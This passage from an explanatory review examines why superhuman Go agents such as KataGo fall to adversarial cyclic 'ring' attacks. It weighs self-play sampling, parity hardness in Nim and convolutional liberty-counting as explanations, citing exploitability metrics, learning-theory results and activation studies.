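KataGo's weaknesses also changed as it trained. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues tested the adversary against saved versions of KataGo playing without search. The strategy that beat the final network also worked well against one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. A strategy that beat the early network did not work against the two later ones. Some of these differences may reflect how well the adversary predicted each version's moves. The results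 show that old weaknesses can disappear while new ones appear, but they don't show an old weakness returning, which a true cycle would require.

### Measuring how badly an agent can lose

Ordinary ratings measure how an agent does against the opponents it happens to meet. Exploitability measures how much it would lose to the opponent best able to beat it. Write $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for the strategies an agent uses as first and second player, and $b(\pi)$ for a best response, the strategy that does best against $\pi$. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the average results for the two players, then in a two-player game where gains and losses cancel,

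$$\text{exploitability} = \frac{u_1(b(\pi_2), \pi_2) + u_2(\pi_1, b(\pi_1))}{2}$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats it every time. If it plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so exploitability falls to 0.25, and it reaches zero when the agent plays all three moves equally often.

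Calculating an agent's exploitability exactly requires finding the best response to it, which in the worst case means searching the whole game. Researchers have done this for one form of two-player poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points, but Go has roughly $10^{170}$. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) instead train a network to find a good response. The network trains against a frozen copy of the agent under test, as in the attack on KataGo that Wang and colleagues developed independently.

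The learner may miss the best response, so its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. Timbers and colleagues tested it in seven small games with hidden information, where they could calculate the best response exactly. Against opponents with fairly good strategies, the learner earned between 94.9% and 99.9% of what the best response would.

For Go, they tested two AlphaZero agents that searched with 800 visits per move. One followed the standard recipe, and the other trained its value network on its own estimates from 25 steps later instead of the final result. The standard agent won only 23% of its games against this variant, but the variant seemed easier to exploit, since the learned opponent beat it in about 40% of games and beat the standard agent in about 20%.

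That comparison is less reliable than it looks, because a better training schedule greatly changed the win rates. When the learner started against an agent using one visit per move and worked up to 800, its win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues interpret the same results as a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. Under either interpretation, the first attempt missed most of the weakness, and it may have missed more in one agent than in the other.

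By the same measure, KataGo does very badly. An adversary wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which gives it an average result of 0.946. If the adversary does equally well with both colours, KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.946 out of a possible 1. Ratings based on games against normal opponents would not have shown this.

Both teams think self-play leaves gaps of this kind. Timbers and colleagues note that a self-play agent has trained on only a particular distribution of play, and that an opponent can take it outside that distribution with legal moves, even poor ones. Wang and colleagues add that training tends to remove the exploits that are easy to find. The remaining exploits will be those that a copy of the agent is unlikely to try.

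### Whether Go itself is non-transitive

If cycles are built into Go, the game itself might partly explain KataGo's losses. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) picture a game's strategies as a spinning top. Height represents general skill, and width represents the amount of rock-paper-scissors behaviour at that level. The top is wide in the middle and narrows towards the tip, where skill almost entirely determines who wins.

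"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Each player in the proof has an identity number and spends the opening encoding it with stones on its own half of the board, where the 180 available points are enough to send 1,000 bits. Once both players know the two numbers, they look up the intended winner in a shared table, and the other player loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of results, so it can arrange the players in a circle where each beats the next. The proof is valid, but nobody trying to win would play like this, so it is little evidence about strong agents.

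The claim that cycles fade near the tip is based on experiments. For each of several games, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents from conventional search programs with different search depths and random seeds, then recorded who beat whom. The real games they tested had the expected shape. But they tested Go on a 3×3 board, and the agents in these experiments did not learn by self-play.

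Human games show a similar pattern. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on a Xiangqi (Chinese chess) program, analysed more than 10,000 games from an online platform and found much stronger non-transitivity among mid-rated players than among the best or worst. As in the tests with search programs, though, the players were not specialists trained to beat one fixed opponent. A sample without such specialists can easily miss cycles like the one that includes KataGo.

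Wang and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the idea that strong Go play is mostly transitive. How serious the challenge is depends on the version of the model. In the simplest version, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Any cycle must then lie within a single layer, so KataGo, the adversary that beats it and the amateurs who beat the adversary would all have to share one. That would put KataGo in the wide middle of the spinning top despite its superhuman rating. A looser version compares whole clusters of strategies, so it allows individual upsets.

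Go allows cycles, but the cycle involving KataGo and its adversary exists only because KataGo misjudges rings. If KataGo judged them correctly, the adversary would lose like any other weak player. Non-transitivity helps explain how the mistake survived so many wins against strong opponents, since none of them tested it, but it does not explain how the mistake arose. Czarnecki and colleagues show that training against a sufficiently large population of different agents can escape many cycles, and this might also expose a mistake like KataGo's sooner.

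### The argument by elimination

Tseng and colleagues identify self-play as a likely cause by ruling out an alternative. Because the cyclic attack works against several programs, they looked for something these programs share. One candidate was the convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. They trained an agent that used a vision transformer instead, and it also lost to a cyclic attack. They conclude that "a likely remaining candidate is the self-play training process".

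The proposed mechanism is that an opponent with the same strength and decision process discourages exploration. Both copies can learn a method of judging groups that works in the games they play but fails badly on rings. Neither has an incentive to build a ring as an attack, because both would evaluate the ring as safe.

This argument by elimination is incomplete. The transformer agent also learned from self-play, so the experiment changed the network but kept the training method. Showing that self-play is responsible would require a strong agent trained another way. Elsewhere in the paper, the team allows that the shared weakness could lie in "deep learning more generally", which would include the task-structure explanation and some forms of the architecture explanation.

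### Why rarity is not enough

The main objection to the sampling explanation is that KataGo regularly plays well in positions it has never seen. Its training produced a few billion positions, while Go has around $10^{172}$, so almost every game reaches a new one early in the middle game. KataGo still judges most of these new positions better than any person could, because what it learned from other fights carries over. Fights over rings follow the same rules about liberties and eyes, so the rarity of rings does not explain why that learning fails to carry over to them.

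Comparing the agents with people makes the problem harder. Professionals see a notable ring only every few years, and amateurs have little more reason to study them. Yet Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can defend against the cyclic attacks almost every time by capturing the group inside the ring before losing the ring. Like the agents, people have seen few examples, but they can count a ring's liberties one by one, as they would for any other group.

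Wu's tests suggest that KataGo's trouble is specific to the closed shape. In many of the misjudged positions, breaking the ring at one point corrected the network's estimate, even when the group inside remained surrounded. The network could handle the broken ring even though the position as a whole might be just as unfamiliar. Wu, who made the frequency argument, is more than 70% confident that the main cause is not scarce data alone but scarce data combined with the way a convolutional network counts liberties.

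A defender of the sampling explanation can reply that if a correct rule and a shortcut agree in more than 99.9% of ordinary games, both fit the data almost equally well, and training will favour whichever is easier for the network to learn. More games with rings would separate the two. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn, and the number of rings in the data does not determine that.

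This objection applies less to the gift attack. Superko creates an exception to a pattern that is otherwise safe, and a learner cannot infer from the safe cases alone that the exception matters. A person who had never heard of superko might make the same mistake. The rules of Go make no such exception for rings, so a player who had truly learned to count liberties would need no special lessons about them.

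## The case that some tasks are hard by nature

More examples help only if the learner can turn them into the right rule. Zhou and Riis argue that in one large class of games the learner usually can't, so agents would keep failing even if self-play supplied every kind of position. Their evidence comes from Nim, where a short calculation gives the correct move in any position, so anyone can check the agent's play.

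### Nim and its solution

In Nim, players take turns choosing a heap and removing one or more counters from it. Whoever takes the last counter wins. Zhou and Riis start their smallest game with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, written [1, 3, 5, 7, 9].

A position is winning if the player to move can force a win, and losing if every move leaves the opponent in a winning position. The empty board is losing, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. A single heap is winning, because the player can take all of it. Two equal heaps are losing, because the opponent can copy each move in the other heap.

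Charles Bouton published the general rule in 1901. It uses the nim-sum, a binary number found by writing each heap size in binary and counting the ones in each column. The nim-sum has a 1 in each column with an odd count and a 0 in each column with an even count.

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
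| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nim-sum here is 1001 in binary, or 9. A position is losing exactly when its nim-sum is zero, so the player to move can win by making it zero. This requires flipping the 8s digit and the 1s digit of a single heap. In the first four heaps, this would turn 1, 3, 5 and 7 into 8, 10, 12 and 14, but a move can't add counters. Only the last heap gets smaller, from 9 to 0. The only winning move is therefore to take all nine counters from that heap, leaving [1, 3, 5, 7].

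The rule works because a player who reaches a nim-sum of zero can return to it after every reply, until the board is empty. Any move from zero changes one heap, so it leaves at least one column odd. Some heap then has a 1 in the leftmost odd column, and flipping that heap's digits in all the odd columns makes the heap smaller and every column even.

Each digit of the nim-sum is a parity, which records whether a count of ones is odd or even. To play Nim perfectly, an agent must get several of these parities right at once.

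### From Nim to other games

Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same legal moves in every position. Chess and Go are not impartial, because each player has their own pieces or stones. The Sprague-Grundy theorem covers impartial games that must end and in which the last player to move wins. Every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap, and the size of that heap is the position's Grundy value. This value is the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that is not the Grundy value of any position reachable in one move.

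Suppose players may remove only one or two counters from a heap. The empty heap has Grundy value 0. A heap of one can only become empty, so its value is 1, and a heap of two can become either of these, so its value is 2. A heap of three can become a heap of two or one, with values 2 and 1. The smallest number missing from those values is 0, so a heap of three has value 0 and is a loss for the player to move. When a game splits into independent parts, the nim-sum of their Grundy values determines who wins.

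Zhou and Riis give an example from Sprouts, a pencil-and-paper game of joining dots with curves. One small arrangement of dots has Grundy value 3 and cannot interact with the rest of the drawing. A position made of 20 copies of it is equivalent to Nim with 20 heaps of three.

They conclude that their findings extend to impartial games in general. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) described the paper, by then published in the journal Machine Learning, as identifying "an entire category of games" where AlphaGo's training method fails. The experiments tested only Nim, though, and Riis, one of the two researchers, narrowed the claim in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024). He points out that not every impartial game contains a hard parity problem, and that working out the Grundy values can be much harder than combining them. An agent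 that mastered Nim could still fail at another impartial game for a different reason.

### Why partial patterns earn no credit

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which shifts every weight slightly after each batch of examples in the direction that reduces the error. This works well when an incomplete rule is better than none. A chess network that has learned only to count queens predicts the winner better than chance, so training can keep that rule and refine it.

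Parity has no such first step. If one bit of a random ten-bit string is hidden, the number of ones is equally likely to be odd or even, whatever the other nine bits are. A rule that uses nine bits is therefore right half the time, the same as a rule that uses none.

Something similar happens in Nim. On the five-heap board, the largest heap can hold 0 to 9 counters. Whatever the other four heaps contain, exactly one of those ten sizes makes the position losing. If all ten sizes are equally likely, seeing only the other four heaps does not change the odds that the position is losing. Zhou and Riis call this property statistical neutrality and contrast it with Go and chess, where part of the board usually gives some indication of who is ahead.

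Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved how severe the problem is for one simple type of network. They write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of a set $S$ of bits is their product, $p_S(x)$. The network $N$ has one hidden layer of $n$ units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the bits plus a constant if the total is positive, and zero otherwise. The starting weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Training adds random noise of the same size to each step of gradient descent and tries to minimise

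$$F = -\mathbb{E}\left[N(x)\,p_S(x)\right]$$

where the average runs over all strings of $d$ bits, each equally likely. A network that always outputs zero scores 0, and one that computes the parity exactly scores −1. The theorem requires that $d \geq 30$ and

$$|S| \geq 72\,\max\{\ln(6nd\sigma),\ \ln(5nd\sigma^2(T+1))\}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of bits in the parity and $T$ is the number of training steps. Then, with step size $\eta$, the trained network satisfies

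$$|F| < e^{-|S|/18}$$

with probability at least $1 - \left(\frac{\eta\sqrt{T}}{2\sigma} + T + 2\right)e^{-|S|/18}$. Unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large, training achieves practically nothing.

The proof shows that the gradient is tiny for almost every setting of the weights. Its size depends on how strongly the parity correlates with whether a hidden unit is active, and for random weights this correlation shrinks exponentially as $|S|$ grows. The added noise is then much larger than the gradient, so the weights move at random.

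Training in this theorem uses the exact average over all possible inputs, which amounts to having unlimited data, so the failure cannot come from too few examples. The network is not too simple either, because $|S| + 1$ hidden units are enough to compute the parity exactly. Suitable weights exist, but training doesn't find them, so the "representational bottleneck" that Zhou and Riis describe is a misleading name for this difficulty.

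Game agents don't train on the loss the theorem assumes, and for the more usual squared error Shoshani and Shamir proved a similar result only for a network with a single unit. They did not cover ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small batches of examples. The theorem also applies only to very long inputs. With 128 hidden units, $\sigma = 1$ and 1,000 steps, a parity over the whole input would need nearly 1,500 bits for the theorem to apply, and the seven-heap Nim board has 49 counters.

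Much shorter parities are hard to learn in practice. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023) cites experiments in which an ordinary fully connected network did no better than guessing once the strings reached 30 bits.

### Data that makes parity learnable

*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the weak-gradient argument to any regular architecture and loss function, except when the distribution of inputs is carefully tuned. This exception matters for self-play because the agent's own moves determine the distribution.

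Suppose the answer is the parity, or product, of six bits, and each bit is −1 only 10% of the time instead of half the time. The product is +1 with probability 66% when a given bit is +1, and 34% when that bit is −1. A single bit now carries information about the answer, so a rule that uses only some of the bits can predict it better than chance.

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, used this effect to prove that the order of the examples can matter. Their data mixes a small share of lopsided strings like these with uniformly random ones. A network with one hidden layer that trains first on the lopsided strings and then on all the data can learn any parity of a fixed number of bits in a number of steps roughly proportional to $d$. If the lopsided strings are rare enough and the examples come in random order,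 noisy gradient descent on a network of similar size needs at least about $d^2$ steps for parities of six or more bits.

Experiments have found much larger gaps. In *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025), transformers trained on gradually harder parity problems reached over 99.9% accuracy with about 200 samples. Without that progression, they needed about a million.

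Sometimes mixing lengths in the training data is enough to make a task learnable. Zhou and Riis's 2023 paper describes a test on an LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time and carries a memory forward. The LSTM failed to learn parity from 100,000 random strings of exactly 50 bits, but learned it from the same number of strings with random lengths from 1 to 50 bits. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training on answers of different lengths together.

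Self-play at Nim naturally produces such a mixture, because positions get simpler as counters are removed. To imitate this, Zhou and Riis trained LSTMs on strings with varying numbers of ones. The networks succeeded less often as the strings grew from 20 to 100 bits, and at 100 bits they failed to learn parity when more than 5% of the labels were wrong. The share of wrong labels is probably far higher early in self-play, when both copies of the agent move almost at random. Task difficulty and training data quality are therefore hard to separate in Nim, because self-play provides a helpful mix of positions but labels them unreliably.

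### Results on five, six and seven heaps

For their main experiments, Zhou and Riis built an AlphaZero-style agent around an LSTM because such a network can in principle compute parity. A single layer of 128 units fed both the policy and the value outputs. The input was a string with a 1 for each counter still on the board, a 0 for each one removed and a −1 between heaps. Adding more layers often made training unstable.

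The agent learned three versions of the game, with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 9, 11 or 13 counters. The researchers tracked its progress with an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength in chess, calculated from games against all its earlier versions. They also used the nim-sum to check whether the policy network's top-ranked move was correct and whether the value network predicted the right winner.

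| Heaps | Possible positions | Visits per move | Elo rating | Policy network's favourite move | Value network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | rose quickly | much better than random | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | rose slowly | smaller advantage over random | above 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | flat after about 420 rounds | close to random | near 50% |

Zhou and Riis interpret this as a collapse of the training loop. They argue that on seven heaps neither network gives the search useful guidance, so the search can't improve either network. They see support for this view in the results of two controls, one with lookup tables instead of a network and one on a version of Nim without parity.

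The policy results fit that account, but the value accuracies are harder to interpret. Only 384 of the 3,840 positions on the five-heap board are losing. If every position were equally likely to be in the test, a network that labelled them all winning would score 90% on five heaps, 92.5% on six and 93.6% on seven. The 90% accuracy reported on five heaps may therefore reflect little knowledge of the nim-sum. The 50% accuracy on seven heaps matches random guessing, as Zhou and Riis note, but is also far below what a network could achieve without computing any parity.

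The training labels may explain why the network did so badly. Since the players alternate, about half the positions in each game are labelled as wins and half as losses. If both copies play badly, these labels have little to do with who should have won. A network that learns nothing more from them will output values near zero, as this one did for the opening position on seven heaps. The result reflects poor labels as well as the difficulty of parity.

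The runs were also short. Zhou and Riis updated the networks on 100 self-play games. If they collected 100 new games in each round, 420 rounds would come to 42,000 games. Random play on seven heaps averages 16 moves per game, and at that length the games would contain about 670,000 positions. That is roughly the number of different positions on the board, and many would be repeats. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they have not proved that an AlphaZero-style agent can't master Nim.

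A later experiment by Riis is stronger evidence for the task-structure explanation, because neither its positions nor its labels came from self-play. Riis generated a million examples from a 20-heap game with up to 15 counters in each heap, and labelled each example with all its winning moves. Riis then trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on most of these examples for 200 passes. The network chose a winning move in only about 8% of the positions held back for testing.

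A second network of the same design also received the board from before the opponent's last move, and it reached more than 99.99%. In these examples the earlier board always has a nim-sum of zero, so the network only has to find what the opponent changed and make a matching change. If the opponent reduces a heap from 5 to 4, flipping its binary 1s digit, the player can reply by reducing another heap from 3 to 2. This requires comparing the two boards at one heap, whereas the first network had to combine all 20 heaps.

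Partway through training, the second network still failed on 46,206 of 100,000 test positions. In all but two of those positions, its move was wrong only in the lowest binary digit, but even that error loses in Nim.

Riis reports only one run of each network, but the gap between them is too large to be due to chance. It also cannot come from wrong labels or from positions that self-play avoided. A million correct examples were not enough for this network when its only input was the current board.

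### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the standard starting position. An expert finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. A champion need not be an expert, because it can steer each game towards positions it knows.

Their example is a Nim board with one heap of two counters and, say, 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. Every later move takes a single counter and involves no meaningful choice, so an agent only has to memorise the first move to be a champion. To be an expert, it must also handle positions where the heap of two remains but some single counters are gone. The winning move is then to leave one counter in that heap if the number of single counters is odd, and none if it is even, so the agent must work out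 the parity of up to 100 bits. A champion that always clears the heap of two on its first move will never practise this calculation.

The trained agents show a similar pattern. The policy network assigned 97.9% of the probability to a winning move at the start of the five-heap game and 92.8% at the start of the six-heap game. But at [1, 3, 5, 5, 9], only two counters away from the five-heap start, it assigned 97.4% to a losing move.

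Zhou and Riis use Elo to measure whether an agent is a champion, but this is a weaker test than their definition requires. They define a champion as an agent that succeeds against any opponent, while the ratings come from games against the agent's own earlier versions. By their definition, KataGo isn't a champion either, since a weak adversary beats it from an empty board.

### A chess position that imitates Nim

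Zhou and Riis also looked for parity problems in chess, using Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They built a position in which whoever has to move on the right side of the board loses. On the left side, pawn moves act like taking one or two counters from heaps of three and two. White wins by moving a pawn from c3 to c4, which corresponds to taking one counter from the heap of three.

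The policy network gave this move a probability of 20.7%, and gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move from a2 to a4. The value network evaluated both moves correctly, estimating White's chance of winning at 90.3% after the correct move and 18.4% after the losing one. The search switched to the correct move after a few visits.

The position is weak evidence that chess programs cannot handle parity, because it involves only two small heaps and the value network evaluated the important moves correctly. The resemblance to Nim is also loose. If players could always take one or two counters, emptying the heap of two would also win, because a heap of three has a Grundy value of 0. In chess, a pawn can advance two squares only on its first move, so the network must also account for details unrelated to parity.

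### Whether the argument carries over to Go

The many features that Wu lists for ring fights in Go combine into too many cases to learn one at a time. This suggests a parallel with Nim, because an agent needs a general rule to play all of these cases well, as it does in Nim. Wu thinks it is somewhat arbitrary which case a particular adversary learns to exploit, because once it finds one that works, its training gives it little pressure to look for others. Beating that adversary would therefore leave many other cases untested.

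But a large family of cases does not by itself make a task hard for these networks. Wu says the same of ordinary capturing races, some of which are difficult even for professionals who have studied them all their lives. KataGo plays these races well because self-play explores them reasonably thoroughly. So Wu's account of rings, which combines scarce data with poor generalisation, does not depend on the task being hard in itself.

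Counting liberties also lacks the property that makes parity so difficult. A player who misses a few of a ring's liberties still gets a total that is close to correct, and that total usually shows whether the ring is in danger. Training therefore rewards partial rules. One liberty can decide a close race, but KataGo also misjudges rings when the race is not close.

Few people could play seven-heap Nim well without learning the nim-sum, so an agent's failure there is not clearly brittleness. In Go, by contrast, amateurs can defend a ring by ordinary counting. The Nim experiments show that self-play can miss a short rule, but they don't explain why KataGo misses one that beginners can apply.

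### What "inherent" can mean

Zhou and Riis call the networks' difficulty with parity inherent, yet a conventional program can compute a nim-sum with one short loop. It starts at zero and adds each heap in binary without carrying. Counting liberties takes a slightly longer program, which starts at one stone, visits every connected stone of the same colour once, and counts the different empty points next to them. The count is exact for any group, including a ring.

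Some impartial games are hard in a much stronger sense than Nim, where an efficient program can determine the winner from any position. In one version of Geography, players take turns moving along the arrows of a network without revisiting a point. No efficient program can determine the winner from every position in this game unless two classes of problem, P and PSPACE, are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different.

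Parity is therefore hard only for some kinds of learner, and small changes to a learner can remove the difficulty. Gaussian elimination, a classical method, finds an unknown parity from about $d$ examples by treating each one as an equation. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, proved that even the starting weights can decide the outcome. A network with one hidden layer can learn the parity of its whole input perfectly in a reasonable number of steps when it starts with random weights of +1 and −1. When the starting weights come from a normal distribution, the same training does no better than guessing. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows that transformers can also learn parity efficiently if they write out intermediate results.

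Shoshani and Shamir accept that any hardness result for a fixed rule is "necessarily algorithm- and model-dependent", since an algorithm could output that rule without learning anything.

Riis proved a different kind of limit, on what a network can compute however it is trained. No network of manageable size can find a winning move on every Nim board if its number of layers is fixed and its weights and thresholds stay within fixed bounds as the board grows. The limit does not apply to the LSTM in the seven-heap experiments, because an LSTM takes more steps as its input gets longer and can keep a running nim-sum. Riis also notes that the proof does not cover ordinary networks with unrestricted weights or settle what networks can learn in practice.

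A defender of the task-structure explanation can grant all of this, because the dispute is about general-purpose networks that start with standard weights and learn by gradient descent from the results of their own games. These agents have no built-in routine for computing nim-sums, and they do not receive a previous board whose nim-sum is certain to be zero. If they fail however long they play, more self-play will not solve the problem, even if a three-line program would succeed.

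This reply is sound, but it makes the task-structure explanation harder to separate from explanations based on the learner's design or on sampling. The design is part of the cause if different starting weights or an extra input removes the difficulty, and sampling is part of the cause if a different mix of examples does. The task itself is the best explanation when the difficulty remains after reasonable changes to both the learner and the examples. Parity over long random strings is a good candidate, since Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that it is hard for gradient descent across an extremely broad class of architectures. There is no comparable result for counting the liberties of a ring.

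## The case that the network's architecture is to blame

A program that counts a ring's liberties has to keep track of which stones it has already visited, or it will go round the ring again and count the same liberties twice. Wu suspects that KataGo makes roughly this mistake because of the way information moves through a convolutional network, the design that AlphaZero and most of its successors use.

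### Counting by passing messages

A convolutional layer computes new values for every point on the board from the old values at that point and its eight neighbours. Information therefore travels one point per layer and needs 18 layers to cross a 19×19 board. Each layer also has its own weights, so a routine that takes twenty steps needs twenty layers, and training has to learn each step separately.

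Wu compares this to a game of telephone, and suggests that such a network would naturally learn to count liberties by passing partial totals along a group. For example, if the total from a stone's eastern neighbour is three and the stone has one liberty of its own, the network passes a total of four to the stone's western neighbour.

Write $\ell_i$ for the number of empty points next to stone $i$, and $m_{i\to j}$ for the message from stone $i$ to a connected stone $j$. All messages start at zero, and each layer updates them by the rule

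$$m_{i\to j} \leftarrow \ell_i + \sum_{k \neq j} m_{k\to i}$$

where the sum covers the stones connected to $i$ other than $j$. Leaving out $j$ prevents a message from going straight back to its sender. Each stone estimates the group's liberties by adding all its incoming messages to its own count.

In a row of three stones, A, B and C, with nothing else nearby, A and C each touch three empty points and B touches two, so the group has eight liberties. After one layer, B has received 3 from each side and has the right total, 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. A and C have received only B's 2, so their totals are 5. In the second layer, B passes on what it received from the far end, and A and C also reach 8. Further layers change nothing, because messages stop at the end of the row.

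The same rule works on any tree-shaped group, meaning one whose stones may branch but never form a loop. The network would also need to correct for empty points that touch the group on more than one side, because the rule counts those points once for each side.

In this example, a square ring of 16 stones surrounds a 3×3 area. The ring has four liberties, one outside the middle of each side, and enemy stones occupy all the remaining points next to it. The table shows the total at one corner stone, which has no liberties. In the last column, an enemy stone has replaced the stone at the opposite corner. This breaks the ring without changing its number of liberties, and the stones inside still can't get out, because Go stones don't connect diagonally.

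| Layers | Total in the closed ring | Total in the broken ring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 32 | 16 | 4 |
| 48 | 24 | 4 |

After eight layers, both totals are right. The messages in the broken ring then stop at its two ends, but those in the closed ring keep circulating in both directions and add the same four liberties again on every lap. The inflated total would make a group that is about to run out of liberties look very safe.

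Avoiding the error requires messages that also record which stones they have passed. Wu notes that programmers often make the same mistake, writing code that works on trees but fails on loops because it doesn't track visited nodes. Keeping that record would take more of the network's capacity, be harder to learn, and bring little benefit while vulnerable rings are so rare. The network can handle small rings without it because a few layers cover the whole shape and self-play produces plenty of examples.

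Wu's explanation therefore depends on both the convolutional design and the scarcity of rings. Wu is more than 70% confident in that combined explanation, even if the details of the counting routine turn out to be wrong.

### Liberties or eyes

KataGo already receives liberty counts as an input, so it may seem odd that it would miscount them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* explains that a conventional algorithm calculates these counts because Go programs occasionally failed to detect that a very large group was one move from capture.

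Wu answers that strong play depends on a looser quantity called "fighting liberties", the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. For example, if a group has two liberties, one of which is an eye, and the opponent must make a protective connection before filling the other, capture takes three moves and the group has three fighting liberties. The number can also depend on a ko or on which enemy group is attacking. Wu expects networks to handle such a complicated quantity with many heuristics instead of an exact rule. Wu made this point in a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero's network.

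The same comment suggests that miscounting eyes may matter more than miscounting liberties. A group with two or more eyes lives whatever surrounds it, while a group with many liberties but no eyes can still die if all the groups around it are safe. Nearly every example in the training data confirms that two eyes are enough. If the network counted part of an eye again on each lap of the ring, it would evaluate the ring as unable to die. This would fit well with KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning, which is often 99% until just before the capture.

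In the 2026 interview with Go Magic, Wu was more cautious, saying that people are "not entirely sure why" networks make this kind of mistake. Wu's example was the two-headed dragon, a living ring whose eyes both look false. The usual rule for false eyes would lead a network to classify this group as dead, whereas the cyclic attack relies on KataGo evaluating a doomed ring as safe. These errors are opposite, so the false-eye rule cannot by itself explain the attack.

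### Breaking the ring

Wu's main evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudges. Breaking the ring of stones often corrects the estimate, even when the stones inside stay surrounded. This holds whether most of the ring's liberties are outside it or shared with the stones inside.

KataGo solves many ordinary life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties in its interior, so a sceptic doubted that a counting error could fully explain its consistent failure on rings. Wu replied that the theory predicts both results, because the ordinary problems contain no large loop.

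Wang and colleagues made even smaller edits. In one position from a real game, they changed the colour of a single stone in the ring. The edit did not affect any group's liberties or survival, or the best next moves. It changed the score by at most one point, too little to alter who was ahead. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

These tests show that closing the loop triggers the error, but not what the network calculates. A network that used some other shortcut for loops could respond to the edits the same way.

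The team's Go expert found that KataGo could also misjudge a ring with one stone missing. This fits the literal counting routine less well, because messages that travel only through connected stones would stop at the gap. The network may treat stones as connected when their owner can easily join them, which an enemy stone in the gap would prevent. This is plausible, because strong players do the same, but it makes the theory harder to test.

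### What happens inside KataGo

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error in KataGo's activations, the values its layers produce for a given position. They used three pairs of positions. The positions in each pair differed by one or two stones, and the ring was closed in one and broken in the other. They built the first pair by hand, took the second from a human's game against KataGo, and adapted the third from one of the adversary's games. The rings in the first two pairs were doomed, while the ring in the third was alive.

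At layer 26 of 41, a few of the 256 channels differed sharply between the closed and broken rings. In two of them, labelled M4 and K15, the difference covered the entire board. This difference was fainter in the third pair, where the ring really was safe. As a control, the team changed a stone near a ring that was already broken, and M4 and K15 showed no unusual difference.

They then compared nine versions of KataGo, the last two of which had trained on ring positions. On the same ring position, the 2022 network that lost to the adversary and the newest version differed most clearly in the layer 26 channels that breaking the ring had also affected, so training on rings had changed the network in much the same place.

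It is less clear what the channels represent. Wang and colleagues warn that the channels may not be the root cause, because the differences between versions became pronounced in earlier layers, around layer 16 and especially layers 21 and 22. The two channels might just carry the network's estimate of who is winning, which changes when the ring breaks. That would explain why the difference covers the whole board instead of following the ring, and why its sign depends on whose turn it is.

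A stronger test would be to change the suspect channels directly and check whether KataGo's evaluation of the ring improves. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* used this method on ladders and found that one early channel was overwhelmingly important to how Leela Zero judged them. Wang and colleagues only compared activations, so their results support the link to closed rings but not the specific claim that KataGo counts liberties repeatedly.

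### A transformer that also loses to rings

If convolution is the problem, a strong agent without it should do better. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, a network that treats each part of the board as an item in a sequence. Its attention layers let every item draw directly on every other, so information can cross the board in a single layer instead of passing from neighbour to neighbour.

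Researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a 16-layer transformer and otherwise stayed close to KataGo's training method. The new agent learned only from its own self-play games, so it could not inherit KataGo's mistakes by copying its play. Training took 563 GPU-days, about 3.5% of what KataGo's 2022 network had used.

The vision transformer agent was slower to train than a convolutional agent and weaker with the same compute per move, but the team estimates that it matches the best human players at 32,768 visits. *Vision transformer*, a page on FAR.AI's website, describes three games the agent played against professionals at 65,536 visits. The agent beat Yilun Yang, ranked 7-dan, and split two games with Ryan Li, ranked 4-dan. Li won the first after the agent made a mistake in a complicated corner opening that had troubled earlier Go programs. Li agreed to avoid that opening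 in the second game, which the agent won.

The original cyclic adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer agent at 512 visits. After further training against that agent, an adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, far more visits than the agent needs to match top professionals. Pelrine also beat the agent with a cyclic attack, without computer help.

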